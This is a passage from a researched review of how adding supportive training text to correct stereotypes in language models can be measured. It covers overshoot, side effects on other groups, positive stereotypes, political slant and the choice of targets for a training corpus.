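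A model can also have a strong association that barely affects its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models on Chilean surnames. When forced to guess status, Gemini 3.6 Flash rated people with elite-associated surnames 62 percentage points more likely to be high status than people with common surnames. Yet changing the surname had almost no effect on how it scored otherwise identical applicants. Across all the models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, though eight models are too few to measure it precisely.

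Supportive text could therefore improve an internal score without helping anyone, if the model wasn't using the association in its decisions. It could also improve the score but leave a harmful behavior in place. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a real improvement using the score alone.

### When the test questions change

Models can also do well on a familiar test but badly on a new version of it. Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Benchmark*, used BBQ questions that the scenario doesn't answer, so the right response is to say there is no way to know. They had a language model reword the questions and turn the short scenarios into longer, more realistic ones with different people. The table shows how often eight models gave a definite answer anyway.

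| Version of the test | Gender, race, religion, nationality | Age, disability, appearance, class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 30% |
| Question reworded | 27% | 33% |
| Scenario and question rewritten | 54% | 61% |

Most of the increase in definite answers came from the new scenarios, and rewording the question made little difference. Phi-4 gave definite answers to 7% of the original questions about the first set of groups and to 63% of the fully rewritten ones. Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the format of well-known tests instead of learning to avoid assumptions.

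The actual increase in stereotyping is probably smaller than these figures, because the researchers counted every definite answer, including ones that contradicted a stereotype. Some rewritten scenarios may also have contained an answer. Three language models screened them, but two human reviewers disagreed with the screening on 11% to 29% of the cases they checked. Even so, a correction that works only on a test's original wording would be of little use.

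The measured effect also depends on whether the test shows the model one text or two. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning generally reduced dialect bias when a model judged one text at a time. When the model compared two texts directly, as it would if a recruiter asked it to rank applicants, the changes were smaller and less consistent, and bias increased for several traits, including intelligence and laziness.

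### A test plan

A developer can check for most of these problems by running the same tests on all three versions of the model after the last stage of training.

1. Generated text. Give the models the kinds of requests that users will make, including hostile ones, and have members of the group rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Use some requests that nobody has published.
2. Task results. If the model will moderate comments or rank applicants, measure its errors on that task for each group. Keep a sentence-pair score as a cheap early check, preferably with a second pair for the opposite trait.
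3. Subgroup scores. Report every subgroup separately, along with its distance from neutral, since an average can hide a subgroup whose score got worse.
4. Untargeted groups. Run the same tests for groups the added text wasn't about. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one kind of bias can increase others.
5. General ability. Compare both sets of trained copies with the original. If they lose the same amount, as in Görge and colleagues' experiment, the training method is the likely cause and the developer should change that first.
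6. Several seeds. Train at least five copies on each kind of text. If scores typically vary by 2 points between seeds (one standard deviation), the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points. A difference of less than about 3 points could then easily be chance.
7. A stated threshold. Before seeing any results, write down the smallest improvement over ordinary text that would count as success and the largest loss that would be acceptable elsewhere.

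Finding no statistically significant loss is not enough to show that the limit on losses was met, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss real harm. Abdullah X set a margin of 0.10 standard deviations in either direction before the test and counted an effect as negligible only if the data ruled out anything larger. Five of the eight models passed. Two of the others, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, showed no detectable favoritism toward elite surnames but failed because their results were too imprecise. A developer whose results for an untargeted group are that imprecise should report that the effect is unknown and train more copies or add test questions.

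## New skews that the added text can introduce

Supportive text can correct the stereotype it targets but give the model a new bias, often one that a test for the original stereotype can't detect.

### Overshoot

A correction overshoots when it goes past neutral and reverses the bias. If a toxicity classifier were trained on too many harmless passages containing "gay", it would treat the word as a sign of harmlessness and miss abuse that contains it.

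The harm from overshoot in a language model depends on the stereotype. "Heterosexual people are sinful" is as insulting as the same sentence about LGBTQ+ people, so a model that strongly prefers it has acquired a new prejudice. Several models fine-tuned on LGBTQ+ tweets had sentence-pair scores below 50, but such a score doesn't by itself prove a new prejudice. Overshoot can affect a model's writing, though. Swapping male words for female ones made one model write more female words about every kind of job.

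For other stereotypes, even the neutral point is unclear. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. More than half measured associations, rather than testing facts or values, and didn't specify whether the model should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. One of their examples is the association between women and shopping, which seems harmful, but a model has to know about it to recognize the stereotype. If a test doesn't define the right answer, a score of 45 could be an overcorrection or a harmless difference.

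Where 50 clearly is the right target, the scoring should penalize both directions. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* uses a combined score that does this:

combined score = language score × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

S is the stereotype score. A model with a language score of 90 gets 72 if S is either 60 or 40, and gets the full 90 only if S is 50.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) lists reversed bias among the main problems in correcting a model. Its method trains a model to forget a set of stereotyped sentences, and adding a few anti-stereotyped sentences to that set slowed the reversal. A developer who adds supportive text could similarly mix in ordinary text about the majority group. It would also help to save copies of the model during training, keep the one closest to neutral, and confirm the result on a second test.

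### Side effects on other groups

A correction for one group can change how a model treats others, because the model learned about all of them from overlapping text. The most detailed study of this comes from Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*. They altered English Wikipedia in three ways:

- deleting sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotyping a group
- deleting every sentence that mentioned the group
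- swapping references to one group for references to another

They applied the deletions separately to text about women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims, and the swaps to gender, race and religion. They used each altered corpus to pretrain two small models, TinyBERT (14 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), and to continue training existing versions of both. They measured stereotyping of all six groups with StereoSet.

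Deletion usually helped the targeted group, moving its score closer to 50 in 44 of 48 cases in the full-corpus tables. In three of the four exceptions, the score passed 50 and ended up farther from it on the other side, and all three were in TinyBERT. For instance, deleting every mention of men before pretraining moved the score for men from 51.8 to 45.9.

The other groups' scores moved away from 50 in more than a third of cases and toward it in more than half. The table shows what happened when the researchers deleted stereotyped sentences about men.

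| Model and stage | Men | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, pretraining | 51.80 → 49.59 | 51.53 → 51.89 | 53.17 → 56.51 |
| TinyBERT, further training | 51.48 → 48.78 | 53.08 → 53.82 | 54.66 → 52.12 |
| GPT-2, pretraining | 56.97 → 54.38 | 56.27 → 55.52 | 55.59 → 52.75 |
| GPT-2, further training | 63.21 → 63.18 | 61.08 → 61.89 | 55.21 → 55.47 |

Stereotyping of women rose in three of the four cases, but by less than a point each time. The changes for Black people were larger and went in both directions. The biggest side effects involved religion. After further training on text that never mentioned white people, TinyBERT's score for Christians rose from 56.5 to 63.7.

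Zheng and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so chance could explain many of these shifts. Scores for Christians often differ by multiples of about 1.2 points, which suggests that a single test item can shift a score by that much. The same TinyBERT results appear under two different treatments of text about Muslims, probably because of a copying error. The researchers describe the baseline in one table as the released TinyBERT, not a copy they had trained on unaltered Wikipedia, so some of the change may come from retraining.

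Results on a second bias test sometimes contradicted those on the first. Deleting stereotyped sentences about Muslims before pretraining TinyBERT improved its StereoSet score for Muslims from 64.3 to 61.1. But the model's CrowS-Pairs score for religion went from 46.7 to 62.9, much farther from neutral.

The side effects may not disappear in larger models. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on text that did not mention women. Its score for women fell from 70.7 to 66.3 and its score for Muslims fell from 59.5 to 55.5, while its scores for Black people and Christians each rose by 1.3 points. This result also came from a single run.

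*No Free Lunch* provides broader evidence from ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and four ways of correcting their biases. The combined score for the targeted bias category improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments, while scores for untargeted categories got significantly worse in 31.5% of tests. Some of this decline reflected lost language ability rather than greater prejudice, since the combined score measures both. The corrections changed the model's internal activity, weights or prompt, not its training text.

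None of these experiments added supportive text. Such text can affect other groups more directly because it often expresses opinions about them. Posts by gay people who grew up in strict churches may teach a model sympathy for gay people and suspicion of Christians. Wald and Pfahler found that a model wrote less favorably about gay people after training on a Muslim forum. Removing attacks on other groups from the added text should reduce this effect. Including writers who belong to both groups, such as gay Christians, might also reduce it, because their text mentions the two together without treating them as opponents.

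### Praise that reduces people to a type

Affirming text can create a positive stereotype if it keeps praising a group for the same few qualities. *StereoDetect* (2025) gives "Asians are good at math" as an example of a positive stereotype, and notes that people may treat members of a group in ways that push them to conform to such stereotypes.

In the invented example from the first section, 1,000 of a million sentences name a group, and "sinful" appears with the group 20 times as often as chance would predict. Suppose "proud" also appears in 1,000 sentences but has no link to the group. A developer then adds 1,000 affirming sentences about the group, of which only 100 contain "proud". The word now appears with the group about 46 times as often as chance would predict, which makes this new association more than twice as strong as the original one with "sinful".

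In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) developed a way to find such associations. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people from 15 combinations of race and gender, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then looked for words that set each group apart. For example, a word counted as typical of Black women only if it was significantly more common in descriptions of them than in both descriptions of white people and descriptions of men.

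The words that stood out included "strength" and "resilience" for Black women and "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and none was negative. The words for nonbinary people were almost all about gender. When describing Black people, the models used inoffensive words from a published list of stereotypes, such as "tall" and "athletic", but none of its insults, such as "lazy". Yet they used words from the list more often than people did when given the same task.

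Positive descriptions of a group can do harm. Cheng and colleagues cite research linking the ideal of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health. They also found that "independent" stood out in GPT-3.5's descriptions of women but not in those of men. Singling out women for a quality they supposedly lack implies that it is unusual among them.

Naming someone's race and gender in a prompt encourages the model to write about those traits, but similar patterns appeared in stories. Words such as "determined" and "dreams" were typical of stories about minority characters, while stories about white people and men had no such theme. In newer tests, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) still found "resilience" and "proud" among the words most typical of descriptions of Black men, though the results depended heavily on how the prompt indicated identity.

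These studies can't show where the stereotypes came from, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained the models or tried to reduce their bias. Text written specifically for training is one plausible source. OpenAI's experiment with 80 commissioned answers left one model associating Jewish people with "intelligence".

Tests that score a model's text for positivity will count this kind of positive stereotype as an improvement. Developers should therefore check which words distinguish the model's descriptions of the group after training on supportive text, and compare them with the control model's words. The best prevention is probably text in which a person's identity is incidental, such as a deaf woman's review of a restaurant.

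### Political slant

Supportive text often comes from political campaigns. Felkner and colleagues, for example, collected tweets by searching for bill numbers and protest hashtags. A model trained on such text may learn the campaigners' opinions along with their respect for the group.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether models pick up political leanings from text without overt abuse. They built six collections, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts from each of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources, and used a classifier to remove hateful passages. They further trained separate copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each collection and measured their responses to 62 political statements.

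The models generally moved toward the politics of their training text. The largest shift was in RoBERTa after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, when its score went from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Most other shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the models to the extremes. Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points and news articles by 0.64, so text from social media may carry a greater risk of political skew.

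The researchers also trained the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech. The table shows each copy's detection scores, out of 100, by the group the hate speech targeted.

| Earlier training text | LGBTQ+ people | Black people | Christians | White people | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 90.2 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 90.0 | 89.8 | 87.7 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
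| Right-leaning news | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.4 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Models trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hatred of minorities, and those trained on right-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hatred of white people. However, the model trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst at detecting hatred of men. The differences are mostly 1 or 2 points, which matters little for a single post but could affect many people on a large platform.

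Feng and colleagues propose combining the predictions of models with different political leanings. On one hate speech dataset, the combination had an F1 score of 83.6, while the separate models averaged 81.0. Combining models often improves accuracy, so the models' political differences may explain little of the gain.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the much larger collections of text used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a clear political leaning, and left-leaning ones were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In the example answers used to turn OLMo 3 into an assistant, left-leaning documents were 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones.

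The researchers compared the positions in the text with the models' positions on eight issues, including migration and welfare. The correlation averaged 0.88, though this doesn't prove that changing the text would change the models' positions. Eight issues is also a small sample, and the correlation for Pythia was not statistically significant.

A model that becomes more respectful of gay people after a correction could appear to move left on political tests, even if its answers on other subjects stay the same. Ceron and colleagues count support for a liberal society as left-leaning, and found that left-leaning documents often concerned the rights of racial and LGBTQ+ minorities. A developer can check for this by scoring questions about the group separately from questions about subjects such as taxes and trade. A shift on taxes after training on LGBTQ+ tweets would be an unwanted slant.

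Balanced answers don't prove that a model has no slant. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) altered the internal activity of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in a politically meaningful direction. The base model began to write partisan text, while the instruction-tuned version kept writing balanced text, even though both models' internal political scores had shifted by the same amount. If this holds for other models, developers should test for slant both before and after post-training.

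The most direct way to reduce slant is to collect text from group members who disagree about politics, along with plenty of text unrelated to politics. Deleting all political text would be a poor substitute, because laws and court cases matter a great deal to some communities.

### Mistakes about discrimination and group differences

A model that learns about a group only from favorable text, such as statements of pride, could understate the discrimination its members face. Campaign material could instead lead a model to assume discrimination in every case.

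The experiments that fine-tuned models on LGBTQ+ text measured stereotypes, so they don't show whether either error occurred. The closest evidence comes from experiments that prompted models. Wang and colleagues wrote eight tests of whether models recognize real or morally relevant differences between groups. One test covered which groups were overrepresented in an occupation, and another covered cases in which American law allows or requires different treatment. Each test had 2,000 questions, and the correct answer treated two groups differently in half of them and the same in the other half.

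Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. The researchers then gave three of the larger models four kinds of instructions to avoid bias, which worsened nearly all of their results on difference questions. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but denied that either sex was after it was instructed to be fair.

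Supportive text need not have this effect, since it can describe differences accurately. The danger is greatest when a developer checks the model only with tests that reward equal treatment. Wang and colleagues use two measures to avoid this:

difference awareness = correct answers to difference questions / all difference questions

contextual awareness = correct answers to difference questions / (those answers + same-treatment questions on which the model singled out a group)

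Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 difference questions correctly and wrongly singles out a group in 300 of 1,000 same-treatment questions. Its difference awareness is 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 300), or 0.67. A model that singled out a group in every answer could score well on difference awareness but not on contextual awareness.

Newer models have the same weakness, but it may be easier to correct than it looks. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four of these tests that involve value judgments. They had each model decide whether group membership should matter in the situation before answering the question. This method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The researchers conclude that models can often recognize relevant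 differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They left out the factual tests, so the method may not help a model that has learned something false.

A developer can keep supportive text accurate by including reliable statistics and group members' accounts of discrimination alongside the praise. The developer should also ask the model factual questions about the group before and after training.

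### What the training text should match

Every correction assumes some idea of what the training text ought to look like, and people disagree about what that should be.

One option is to match each community's share of the text to its share of the population. This is relatively easy to defend because it relies on census figures instead of the developer's opinions. But the developer has to choose between the population of a country, the world or the model's users. A small minority would also get only a small share of the text, perhaps too little for the model to learn its vocabulary. And a corpus that matched a population's opinions would include its prejudices.

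Equal shares would give small groups more text, and anyone can check for them. Görge and colleagues used this standard to measure imbalance. It works well for two groups but badly for many. If mentions were divided equally among the 15,123 identity terms and variants that Klu and Sethi compiled, each would get less than 0.01%. Associating every group equally with a topic can also misrepresent the facts, since the American military draft, for instance, has historically applied only to men.

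A developer can instead choose an ideal and add text until the model comes close to it. Wang and colleagues suggest the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should be arranged to benefit the least advantaged most. That principle would justify adding far more supportive text about a group that people often insult than about one they rarely insult. But a company would then be deciding which values a widely used model should promote. Feng and colleagues also warn that filtering or adding to political text risks censorship and could exclude people from political participation.

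Supporters of rebalancing reply that leaving the training data unchanged isn't neutral either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that quality filters already favor outsiders' often misinformed views of a group over the views of its members. Ceron and colleagues' figures show that ordinary training text is politically uneven too.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats unaltered web text as a fair default, but it doesn't justify any particular correction and can even count against one. If left-leaning documents already outnumber right-leaning ones, adding campaign tweets would reduce the imbalance in how the corpus describes LGBTQ+ people but increase its political imbalance. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document what their training text contains, so that others can trace a model's behavior back to it. They don't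 call for equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text, because they consider true neutrality impossible.

A single target for the whole corpus is probably a mistake. Statements of fact should match the world, including facts about unequal treatment. For insults and moral judgments, such as whether a group is sinful, equal treatment is the better standard, because population statistics couldn't justify a difference. The amount of text about a group should depend on how much the model needs in order to learn the group's language and concerns, which may be far more than the group's share of the population. Developers will still have to make choices about values, and they should publish those choices and involve the people they affect.
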